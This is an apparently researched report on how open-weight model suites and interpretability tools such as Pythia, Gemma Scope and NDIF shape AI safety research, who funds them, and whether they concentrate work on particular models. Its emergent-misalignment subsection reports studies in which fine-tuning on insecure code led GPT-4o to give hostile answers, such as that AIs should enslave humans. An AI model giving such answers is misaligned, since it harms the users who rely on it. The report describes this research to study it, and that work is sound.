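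From that list, the organisers could take a random sample of 400 papers. Two people would read each one separately and record the models in its main experiments, the kind of access its authors had, and the least access that would have been enough. A study might run Llama on a university computer, for example, but only look at its answers, in which case an API would have done. If 40% of the sampled papers used a particular release, the margin of error would be:

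1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.048, or about 5 percentage points

Dependence is harder to measure than use, because nobody can observe the research that would have happened without a release. One approach is to ask researchers who used the release what they would have done without it. They may overstate the importance of a free tool they like, or overestimate their ability to manage without it, so independent experts should answer the same question without seeing the researchers' replies. Repeating a few of the studies on another model could then check some of the answers. If a study is easy to repeat on the other model and gives the same result, it didn't depend much on the original release.

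Releases that cover some models better than others offer another check. Gemma Scope, for example, covers the two smaller Gemma 2 models much more fully than the largest. If the collection attracted research, SAE studies of the two smaller models should have become more common relative to studies of the largest after July 2024. The comparison would need to allow for the largest model being more expensive to run. It would also need a count of SAE studies across all models, since researchers may have switched from Llama to Gemma without doing more work in total.

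It also matters how hard a release would be to replace. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, trained their own copy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and released 104 checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps, compared with EleutherAI's 21. They saved the model every 10 steps at first, then every 50, then every 200. From step 2,000 on, the copy's prediction error stayed within 0.056 of the original's, but at step 1,000 the gap was 0.287. The copy is therefore less exact in the early period that the extra checkpoints are best suited to studying.

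This shows that outsiders can replace part of Pythia, and even improve on it, at the small end, though they needed EleutherAI's public recipe and data to do it. Replacing the largest model would also take much more computing, because training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. A full run of the 12-billion-parameter model takes at least a thousand times as much as 10,000 steps of this one.

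### Emergent misalignment

Individual studies can show what dependence looks like in practice. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, February 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. Afterwards the model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect went away when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code itself was not enough to cause it.

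The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's API. They found the same effect in several commercial open-weight models, most strongly in a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They did not need Pythia, which has no chat training, or a collection of SAEs. They could have made the discovery without any open release, although open weights let others repeat it on a model that no company can withdraw.

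Finding out why it happens required more access. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on bad advice, such as bad medical advice, and found that different fine-tuned models represented misalignment along much the same direction. The researchers could use that direction to control the behaviour.

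The team then tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Ordinary fine-tuning did not achieve this, so they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting narrow solution was less stable than the general one and fit the training examples less well, which suggests that models become broadly misaligned because that is easier to learn. Commercial fine-tuning services generally accept training examples but do not let customers write their own penalty or read the activations, so outsiders could hardly have run this experiment on GPT-4o.

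OpenAI's own researchers could study emergent misalignment without open weights. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at the company published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained SAEs on GPT-4o's activations and found a latent for a "toxic persona" that strongly influenced the effect. Soligo and colleagues released their first results on the shared direction in the same month. If there had been no open weights, the world would probably still have had an explanation by the summer of 2025, but only OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company could have tested it. In terms of the invented table, the evidence would have been weaker, but most of the work would not have vanished.

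The research depended even less on any particular open model. The group also produced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, and in Llama and Gemma models, so researchers without Qwen could have used another model.

### Studies that needed checkpoints or ready-made SAEs

For some questions, researchers have less choice of models. A developer may want to know early in a training run whether the finished model will memorise sensitive text, such as personal details. The developer can look for clues in a smaller, fully trained model or in an early checkpoint of the large model. EleutherAI researchers compared these two approaches on Pythia in a 2023 study, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*.

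Pythia's sizes make it easy to see what such a comparison involves. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 1.41 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter model has 11.85 billion, so training the small one to the end costs about as much as training the large one for this many steps:

143,000 × (1.41 ÷ 11.85) ≈ 17,000 steps

Biderman and colleagues found that a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would memorise better than smaller finished models did. They compared options with the same compute budget, such as finishing a small model or training a large one to step 17,000. The comparison required intermediate checkpoints and the final model from the same run, several model sizes trained on the same data, and the data itself to test for memorisation. In early 2023, they knew of no public suite other than Pythia that offered all of this. Without Pythia, outsiders would probably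 have had to wait at least until February 2024, when Ai2 released its first OLMo models with checkpoints and data.

This study could have appeared even if EleutherAI had trained the Pythia models and kept them private, because some of the people who ran it had also built the suite. Releasing the models mattered for later researchers, such as Dahiya and Blondin.

The same is true of *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a well-known study that used Gemma Scope to investigate why language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. It tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs, sorted these by whether the model could recall facts about them, and searched the SAEs for latents that separated the two groups. Some latents were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not.

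The researchers then changed these latents in the chat model. Increasing an "unknown" latent made the model decline to answer questions about familiar things. Increasing a "known" latent made it more likely to invent answers about unfamiliar ones. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have used a mechanism the base model already had.

Two of the four authors had helped build Gemma Scope, so once again the people who made the release were among its first users. The search covered many layers, and a small group would have struggled to train that many SAEs. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the whole collection took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

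The study as published needed Gemma Scope, but the researchers could perhaps have reached the main result without SAEs. They had already sorted the names into known and unknown, so they could have looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups, as He and colleagues did for refusal in Qwen3.

McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. Researchers did use it for all three. To establish that it enabled their work, Google would need evidence of what they would have done without it, which it has not published.

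### Did the most influential results come from closed models?

People who doubt that open releases matter much can point to Anthropic, whose researchers published two of the most widely discussed interpretability papers of 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). The second is about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model.

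The team replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and drew attribution graphs of its answers. In one example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained latents for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had used the state as an intermediate step. In another example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and latents for the last word of the second line were active before it began that line.

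Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this work on Claude, because it required the model's activations and a transcoder with 30 million latents. The work also covers a more capable model than most that outsiders had good tools for at the time, which is an advantage if the aim is to understand the systems people use.

The methods have a more mixed history. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had shown how to use transcoders to trace circuits, with experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, and Anthropic's team built on that work. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using two small Pythia models. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder paper about three weeks later, using a one-layer model it had trained itself.

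The second case is about as close to a natural experiment on dependence as this field offers. Two groups reached nearly the same result at nearly the same time, one with an open suite and one without. SAEs would still have arrived in the autumn of 2023 if either Pythia or Anthropic had not existed, so their history gives little support to the idea that progress depended on open or closed models alone.

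After Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method, outsiders needed open models to use it. In May 2025 the company released a software library for drawing attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia added a website for exploring them. The library worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, it used the transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. Without them, someone would have had to train a new set before anyone could try the method on Gemma. That would probably have taken months rather than years, since the developers had transcoders for Llama. Gemma Scope 2 recommends its much larger set of transcoders for this kind of analysis.

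Open models have also let other researchers follow up particular findings. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested many open-weight models for the rhyme planning earlier reported in Claude. Adding a direction to the activations at the end of one line changed the rhyme at the end of the next and some of the words leading up to it. This worked in models with as few as about 1 billion parameters and did not require transcoders. They could not check the original graphs for Claude, but they showed that planning ahead is not unique to one company's model.

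For the hallucination result, the open-model study came first. Ferrando and colleagues published their work on Gemma in November 2024. Four months later, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for familiar names switch off a default tendency to decline to answer. The earlier study may have influenced Anthropic's, so the two may not be fully independent.

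A company's researchers can still study the newest behaviour before outsiders can. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Ready-made tools add a further delay, which was about a month for Gemma Scope after Gemma 2 and nine months for Gemma Scope 2 after Gemma 3. If a worrying behaviour first appears in a closed model, outsiders who need both a comparable open model and SAEs for it could wait 4 to 21 months.

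## Are these releases public goods, and who pays for them?

Researchers pay nothing to download Pythia or Gemma Scope, but somebody paid for the chips and staff that produced them. Economists use the term "public goods" for things that everyone can share freely, and they expect markets to produce too few of them. The term fits the released files well, but not the computers that researchers need to use them.

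### What is free to share, and what is not

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop people from using it. Street lighting is an example.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights or SAEs | No | Hardly, once copies are in circulation |
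| Hosted demo or shared service | Only when it is busy | Yes, with accounts or usage limits |
| Chips to run a model | Yes | Yes |

Ten thousand researchers can run copies of the same model without limiting each other's use. A developer can exclude everyone by never releasing the model, but it loses most of that power after release. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Pythia, Qwen3 and Olmicro, is irrevocable by its own terms. If EleutherAI closed, Pythia would remain available for as long as someone kept a copy.

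Custom licences still exclude some people by law, through rules on acceptable use or a revenue threshold like Moonshot AI's.

A hosted demo such as Neuronpedia is what economists call a club good. Its owner can limit who uses it, and serving one more visitor costs almost nothing until the servers are busy, at which point everyone has to wait.

Chips are ordinary private goods. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and each normally takes up two bytes of memory:

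405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

Loading this free file takes at least 11 high-end research chips of the model's generation, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes working with models above about 70 billion parameters as a leap in complexity, even for laboratories that own such chips.

They also recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models became available during that period. The cost and difficulty of running large models are likely part of the explanation, though some researchers probably chose small ones for good reasons, such as comparing their results with earlier work.

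### Why a worthwhile release may never happen

Suppose a model suite would cost $2.5 million to make. Twenty large research teams would each gain $150,000 worth of benefit from it, and 180 small teams would each gain $10,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

total benefit = (20 × $150,000) + (180 × $10,000) = $4.8 million

The suite is worth almost twice what it costs, but no team gains nearly enough to pay for it alone.

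The large teams could split the cost, each paying $125,000 and coming out $25,000 ahead. But a team that stays out gets the full $150,000 benefit without paying, provided the others go ahead. If three teams drop out, the remaining 17 pay about $147,000 each, which is still just worth it. If a fourth drops out, the share rises to $156,250, which is more than the benefit, and the project fails. Every team would prefer to be one of the three that don't pay, but none can be sure how many others will also try to avoid paying.

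Selling access doesn't solve the problem either. At $10,000 all 200 teams would buy, but the developer would collect only $2 million and lose money. At $150,000 it would collect $3 million from the large teams and cover its costs, but the small teams would go without and lose $1.8 million of benefit, even though giving them copies costs almost nothing. Charging large teams and giving small ones free access would work better, and a licence with a revenue threshold does roughly that, but the developer has to guess correctly who can pay.

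The real costs seem to be of a similar size. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million. GPT-3 and the Pythia models each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their computing costs should differ roughly in line with their parameters. The two sets of eight Pythia models have about 49 billion parameters in total, and GPT-3 has 175 billion:

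49 ÷ 175 × $4.6 million ≈ $1.3 million

EleutherAI trained the whole suite twice, which would have cost about $2.6 million. Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which would have cost more than $0.9 million on the same basis. These estimates are very rough. They use 2020 prices, although prices had fallen by the time either team started work, and they leave out salaries and failed experiments. Still, they suggest that one such release costs more than most university groups could spend, but very little by Google's standards.

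The invented example also leaves out people who never download anything. If research on a model suite helps prevent a serious accident, most of the benefit goes to people outside the research teams, who have no reason to pay for the suite either.

The theory predicts that there will be some releases, but too few. Open-weight models are plentiful because companies have their own reasons to publish them, but releases that mainly help researchers are in short supply. Ai2 presents Olmicro as filling a gap that opened as language models moved on from Pythia, and it took three and a half years for anyone to release such a direct successor.

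### Hosting and upkeep

A release goes on costing money after publication. At two bytes per parameter, all the Pythia checkpoints together take up:

49 billion × 2 bytes × 154 ≈ 15 terabytes

Hugging Face stores files like these and pays for the bandwidth when people download them. In August 2026, Ai2 announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly 2,000 terabytes. Hugging Face also exempted Ai2's files from its usual limits on download speed. The limits show that downloading is slightly rival in practice, even though the files themselves are not. Much of this public good therefore depends on one private company's willingness to host it.

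Model weights don't need maintenance, but someone has to keep the software used with them compatible with new versions of other programs and answer users' questions. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, EleutherAI maintains training libraries that even government agencies rely on. This work is probably harder to fund than a new model because it is less visible and users benefit whether or not they contribute.

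Ai2 argues that full openness makes better use of the money. *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, leaving 18% for the final model. That is about $4.60 spent on experiments for each dollar spent on the final model (82 ÷ 18). A company that publishes only weights shares the resulting model but not what it learned from the experiments. If Ai2 publishes its experiments too, other laboratories can avoid repeating them, though this saves money only where they would have run the same ones. The estimate comes from Ai2's own research on "some cases", so 82% is better read as a high figure than a typical one.

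### A public computer for open models

The US government has funded a service that partly addresses the shortage of chips. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open-weight models and gives researchers access to their activations. The computer scientist David Bau leads the project, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The grant runs until April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record.

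A researcher writes a short program with NNsight, a free software library from the same team. The program specifies a model, a text, and which activations to read or change. NNsight turns these instructions into a compact description and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model already in memory. NDIF sends back only the results the researcher asked for.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and used three lines of code to set three units in one layer to a high value. This reversed the meaning of the model's answer, which became a word like "lie". A researcher can test a program like this on a small model at home, then run it almost unchanged on a large one through NDIF.

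On an ordinary university cluster, each group reserves its own chips and loads its own copy of the model, so ten groups studying the largest Llama 3.1 would tie up at least 110 chips. With NDIF, they can share one copy on 11 chips. This makes the chips less rival, but the groups may have to wait for each other, and someone still has to pay for the chips.

NDIF excludes some researchers from its computers. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NNsight is available worldwide, but the NSF-funded computers are open only to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A researcher in Nairobi or Berlin with neither can download the same weights and software but has to find computing power elsewhere.

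NDIF and open-weight models are economic complements, so each makes the other more valuable. NDIF can host the largest Llama 3.1 because Meta released its weights, and according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, it can also load checkpoints on request. It can't host a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Its designers built it for many short experiments, some lasting a fraction of a second, so groups that want to retrain a model with different data still need their own machines.

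### Who has paid so far

#### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord and became a non-profit institute in early 2023. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists EleutherAI's backers at the time as the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the cloud-computing companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. The article does not include how much each contributed.

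Some of the help was the computing used to train the Pythia models, for which Biderman and colleagues thank Stability AI in their paper. By the rough estimate above, that computing was worth nearly as much as EleutherAI's annual budget in 2025, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts at under $3 million. By that year, EleutherAI also had grants from the Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

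Donors were wary that EleutherAI would become a company. Its director, Stella Biderman, told the Chronicle that foundations often ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI had collected about $137 million in donations as a non-profit before it created a for-profit arm in 2019. Biderman turned down a well-known venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than thirty times its budget, if it gave up its charitable status.

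Staff are hard to keep on such a budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired people away from EleutherAI at three or four times their previous pay. EleutherAI had 20 full-time researchers when it became a non-profit and now lists 15 full- and part-time staff. It no longer tries to build the largest open models, because richer organisations do that. It concentrates instead on research, datasets and software.

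#### Ai2

Ai2 has had far more money, mostly from one source. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014 and gave it $125 million around 2018, the year he died. His estate then supported it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that was set up on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. The fund also supports other causes.

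In 2025 Ai2 also won $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA. That averages about $30 million a year, more than ten times EleutherAI's budget, although four universities share in the project. Ai2 brought the project's new computers online in May 2026.

NSF's explanation is close to the economist's. NSF argues that university laboratories can no longer afford to build and study powerful models, which limits the questions they can ask. But it also appeals to national leadership in AI, and the uses it lists are mainly in materials science, biology and energy. It touches on safety research only by mentioning "core weaknesses" in language models. A year earlier, NSF had justified NDIF partly by citing the Biden administration's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. NDIF continued after President Trump revoked that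 order in January 2025. Public money for open models has therefore lasted through two administrations, but for different reasons, and safety researchers benefit from the newer award mostly as a side effect.

#### Google, Alibaba and Neuronpedia

Google paid for Gemma Scope and Alibaba paid for Qwen-Scope, both from their own budgets. An internal team doesn't have to persuade a foundation to renew its funding every few years, and at Google it can use chips the company designs itself. But a company can also stop funding the work without explaining why. The Google DeepMind team said SAE research was no longer a priority in the same month that it released Gemma Scope 2, so users of the newer Gemma 4 can't count on a third collection.

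Neuronpedia, which lets people use many of these collections without programming, has relied partly on philanthropic grants. It must keep paying for servers and staff, so it depends more on continued donor funding than a file that thousands of people have already downloaded does.

### Why would a company pay?

No research team in the invented example would pay $2.5 million for a suite, but a company might if the release brought it other benefits worth $3 million. Companies that have made such releases have stated some of their reasons, and other reasons are only plausible guesses.

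| Possible motive | Evidence | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping outside researchers | Google DeepMind and Anthropic both give this reason for releasing tools | Stated |
| Getting people to use the company's models | Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope cover only their makers' own models | Inferred |
| Getting free research on its models and methods | Outsiders found many of the faults in Google's SAEs | Inferred |
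| Selling chips | NVIDIA helps pay for open models that train on its chips | Inferred |
| Recruitment | Researchers who use the tools later join AI companies | Inferred |
| Reputation | Google DeepMind advertised Gemma Scope 2 as the largest release of its kind | Inferred |

The stated reason for a release may be true without being the main one. In the first Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues said they hoped the release would make ambitious safety research easier for others. They may well have meant it, but they also needed their company's permission, and the people who gave it may have had other reasons.

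A release by Anthropic helps separate these motives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, then published versions of the tool for popular open models "to support further work".

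Claude's weights are closed, so Anthropic was not trying to win users for an open model of its own. But it gains if outsiders find faults in a method it uses on Claude, as they did with SAEs. Releases may also help with recruitment. Subhash Kantamneni, who helped lead the critical tests of Google's SAEs on 113 tasks, was at Anthropic by the time of this paper. One career is only weak evidence, but released tools do give young researchers a way to show companies what they can do.

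The clearest evidence for the adoption motive comes from outside language models. Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to extend a Google weather model. Ai2 will release the training code. Google is paying a non-profit to make one of its models more useful to scientists, and it is reasonable to suspect a similar aim behind Gemma Scope.

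A company can get nearly all of these benefits without publishing its training data. The weights and a set of SAEs are enough for people to adopt a model, study it and admire its maker. Publishing the data would add legal risk and help competitors. This may be partly why popular models with public training data have become rarer, and why non-profits make most of the fully open releases.

### How secure is the supply? Ai2 in 2026

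Ai2 makes the most complete releases of any large developer, and in 2026 it lost many of the people behind them. On 12 March it announced the departure of its chief executive, Ali Farhadi. Its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was leaving too. Bill Hilf, the board's chairman, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable money.

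Later that month Microsoft hired both of them, along with Ranjay Krishna and Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead Olmo and the $152 million project. By May at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the Olmo group, according to GeekWire. An Ai2 spokesperson called this "a small number of departures". They were a small share of Ai2's roughly 200 staff, but the description understates the loss to the Olmo group, whose experience is hard to replace.

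The open releases may have made these people easier to recruit. When Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, welcomed them, he praised Farhadi for releasing more than 100 models in a year. A non-profit that publishes everything shows competitors which of its engineers to hire, which a company can partly avoid by keeping its research secret.

Lambert also left Ai2 in 2026, though not for Microsoft. In *Farewell Ai2*, on his newsletter Interconnects, he describes the institute's best work as research infrastructure, because it lets outsiders ask questions that Ai2 would never have time for. He doesn't blame colleagues who take jobs in industry, and says he nearly took one himself. He thinks the problem is that scientists can't easily find support for ambitious work on public goods.

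Ai2's funding may also be changing. Anonymous sources with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with money for specific proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy. Some of the sources may have had grievances, but Hilf's public remarks about cost are consistent with their account.

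Ai2's announcements show a turn towards applied work, which began before 2026. In February 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy described Ai2's growing focus on tools for tracking wildlife and detecting illegal fishing. Most of the 2026 headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* are about robots, web agents, climate and medicine. Late that year, Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertised a job adapting models such as Olmo to data on brain cells. Applied projects can still produce open models, but a model of brain cells is of little use to someone studying deception.

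Even so, the releases continued. All programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded before Farhadi left, and the NSF and NVIDIA award continued under Noah Smith, who stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back to lead research on it. On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four releases with Olmicro. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* followed the next day, with a fully open 4-billion-parameter agent for online research. One bad year evidently did not end the releases, at least while a five-year award was paying for the computers.

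November's releases are weaker evidence about the large models. Projects like these take months, so people who have since left may have done much of the work. Olmicro's largest model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Olmo 3 and has had no chat training. DR Tulu 2 shows that Ai2 still does some of the later stages of training, but for a specialised agent. Safety researchers who study refusal or deception need fully open chat models that are reasonably close to the ones companies sell. Lambert thinks that fully open methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind those of the leading companies as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

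## Do releases tie research to particular model families and methods?

A new open chat model competes for researchers' attention with models that already have tools, tutorials and years of published results. Releases may therefore tie research to the model families they cover, as when someone trains a linear probe on Gemma 2 because everyone else uses Gemma 2. They may separately tie research to a method, especially SAEs, as when someone trains new SAEs for an obscure model.

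If researchers concentrate on one model family, they may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in others. The risk of concentrating on SAEs is instead that they may spend years on a tool that does worse than a linear probe at jobs such as detecting harmful requests.

### How a free tool attracts work

Suppose a researcher has nine weeks to study how chat models represent deception, and that setup takes one week for a model family with released SAEs and four weeks for a family without them. That leaves eight weeks of research on the first family or five on the second. The second may be better for studying deception, but each week of research on it has to be at least 1.6 times as productive (8 ÷ 5) to make up for the lost time.

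A free SAE collection also affects which method researchers choose. McDougall and colleagues note that training a good set of SAEs takes much more compute than training a probe or finding a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Researchers gain little from downloading a probe because training one takes so little compute. With a released SAE collection, they don't have to train the SAEs themselves, so some who would have used a probe will probably try an SAE instead.

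Published results attract further work. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tests a new way to train SAEs on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and compares the results with Gemma Scope's SAEs for the same layer. This comparison would not have been possible on a model without a released collection of SAEs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for finding circuits and uses the smallest GPT-2 model for three of its tasks. Earlier researchers had already worked out circuits for those tasks, so the new methods can be checked against their results.

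Advice to newcomers also steers research toward particular models. One individual's online *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 small for SAE research because pretrained SAEs are available, and for learning the basics partly because there are many tutorials.

Google wanted interpretability research to concentrate somewhat on its own models. When Lieberum and colleagues announced the first Gemma Scope, they hoped it would make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

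### The software around the models

Four free tools do much of the routine work:

- **TransformerLens** rebuilds open-weight models in a common format, with labelled points where a researcher can read or change activations. It keeps the original weights. Its drawback is that someone has to add support for each new architecture.
- **NNsight**, the library that also sends experiments to NDIF's shared computers, works with a model's own code instead. It therefore supports new models sooner, though their parts may have unfamiliar names. An add-on called nnterp gives the same parts the same names across models.
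- **SAELens** trains SAEs and loads released ones. Once a researcher has installed it, loading an SAE takes two lines of code, as Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a download page for some of the Gemma 3 SAEs, shows.
- **Neuronpedia** is the website where people look latents up. For each latent it shows the texts that activate it most and usually a short description. Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million latents and lets users change a model's behaviour with them in the browser.

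With a supported model, a researcher can search Neuronpedia for a refusal latent, load the matching SAE with SAELens, use NNsight to increase the latent's activation, and count how often the model refuses. A competent programmer could probably get a first result in an afternoon.

Even the best-supported model families have to wait for some resources. In late January, almost six weeks after Google released Gemma Scope 2, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was still uploading descriptions for some of the models and expected to finish by 14 February. They also mention that one organisation runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so much of the field's SAE software depends on a single small team.

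### The ARENA course

ARENA, the training course for people entering AI safety, shows how teaching material follows releases. Callum McDougall publicly released its SAE exercises in 2024, in *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*. The longest part teaches students to load released SAEs with SAELens, run them on TransformerLens models, and rebuild Neuronpedia's displays. Students who finish it know one set of tools well and will naturally start their own projects with it.

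*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the course plans to switch to the new SAEs. This would move students from Gemma 2 to the newer Gemma 3, but they would still be using Google's models and SAEs. The plan is weak evidence that teachers in general prefer Gemma Scope 2, because McDougall wrote the exercises and later became the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Newcomers may keep meeting the older models elsewhere. In their online demo of the new collection, McDougall and colleagues advise beginners to start with the demo for the first one.

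The ARENA course has broadened the methods it teaches beyond SAEs. *New ARENA material* announced exercises on linear probes, emergent misalignment and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a blog post from about August 2026, lists 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter, only three of which have SAEs in the title.

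### What a researcher must redo to change family

If a team has found a refusal latent in Gemma 3 and wants to repeat the study on another model family, how much work this takes depends mostly on whether somebody has already trained SAEs for the new model.

| Part of the study | What the team must redo | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tell the tools where the new model keeps its layers and activations | Small, if the tools support the model |
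| Prompts | Check how the new model splits the text into tokens, and whether it can do the task at all | Small to moderate |
| Directions and probes | Record the activations again, recompute the directions and choose the layers afresh | Small |
| SAEs | Download them and prepare the activations correctly, or train new ones | Small if they exist, large if they don't |
| Latents | Find the relevant ones and work out what they respond to | Moderate |
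| Comparisons | Run the rival methods again | Moderate |

Small technical differences can cause errors even between similar models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies the smallest GPT-2 alongside five of the copies that the Stanford group trained. The copies add a step that divides attention scores by the layer's number, counting from 1. A program written for the original model would omit this step and give wrong results on the copies without any error message.

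Released SAEs also need their inputs prepared differently. Delisle and Tan could use the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights directly after leaving out tokens that only mark the start, end or padding of a text. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, they had to subtract the average from each activation vector, rescale the vector, and then subtract a learned offset. For Qwen-Scope, they had to guess the cutoff for extreme activations.

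When no collection exists, the cost depends on how many SAEs the study needs. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting invented facts, uses an SAE with 131,072 latents at every one of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the speed Google reported for SAEs of that size, training all of them would take:

42 SAEs × 1 day = 42 days on eight TPUv3 chips

Few university groups would do this just to repeat a finding on a second model, though they could lower the cost by using fewer layers or narrower SAEs.

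A study that needs only one SAE can switch models much more easily. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse questions about biological weapons, took its main results from Gemma 2 and the first Gemma Scope. Google had no SAEs for Gemma 4, so the team trained one. It had also trained an SAE for the small Gemma 2 chat model on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. That SAE has 6,144 latents, compared with at least 16,384 in Gemma Scope's, and the team trained it on a narrow set of biology texts. A determined team can therefore work outside the supported models even at a hackathon, but with a cruder tool.

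Sometimes old code is a larger obstacle than access to a new model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of GPT-2 and Pythia and extended it to Llama 3.1. The original code was public but scattered, and many scripts needed major changes before they would run. TransformerLens supported all three models, so access to Llama 3.1 was probably among the easier parts of the work.

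### How concentrated is the research?

The best count of which models researchers study comes from a neighbouring field, research on what language models know about syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, which reported 3,074 results. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results. BERT and its variants together made up 58%, and the four most studied models made up 62%. Only 13% of the studies compared models like BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, with models like GPT-2, which use only the text before it.

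These are shares of results, not of papers, and one large study can supply hundreds of results. Syntax researchers also have their own reasons to prefer BERT. But the review shows that a field can concentrate on one model without anything like Gemma Scope. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early release, its strong performance and its suitability for many questions. If Gemma is popular with interpretability researchers, some of the same reasons could apply.

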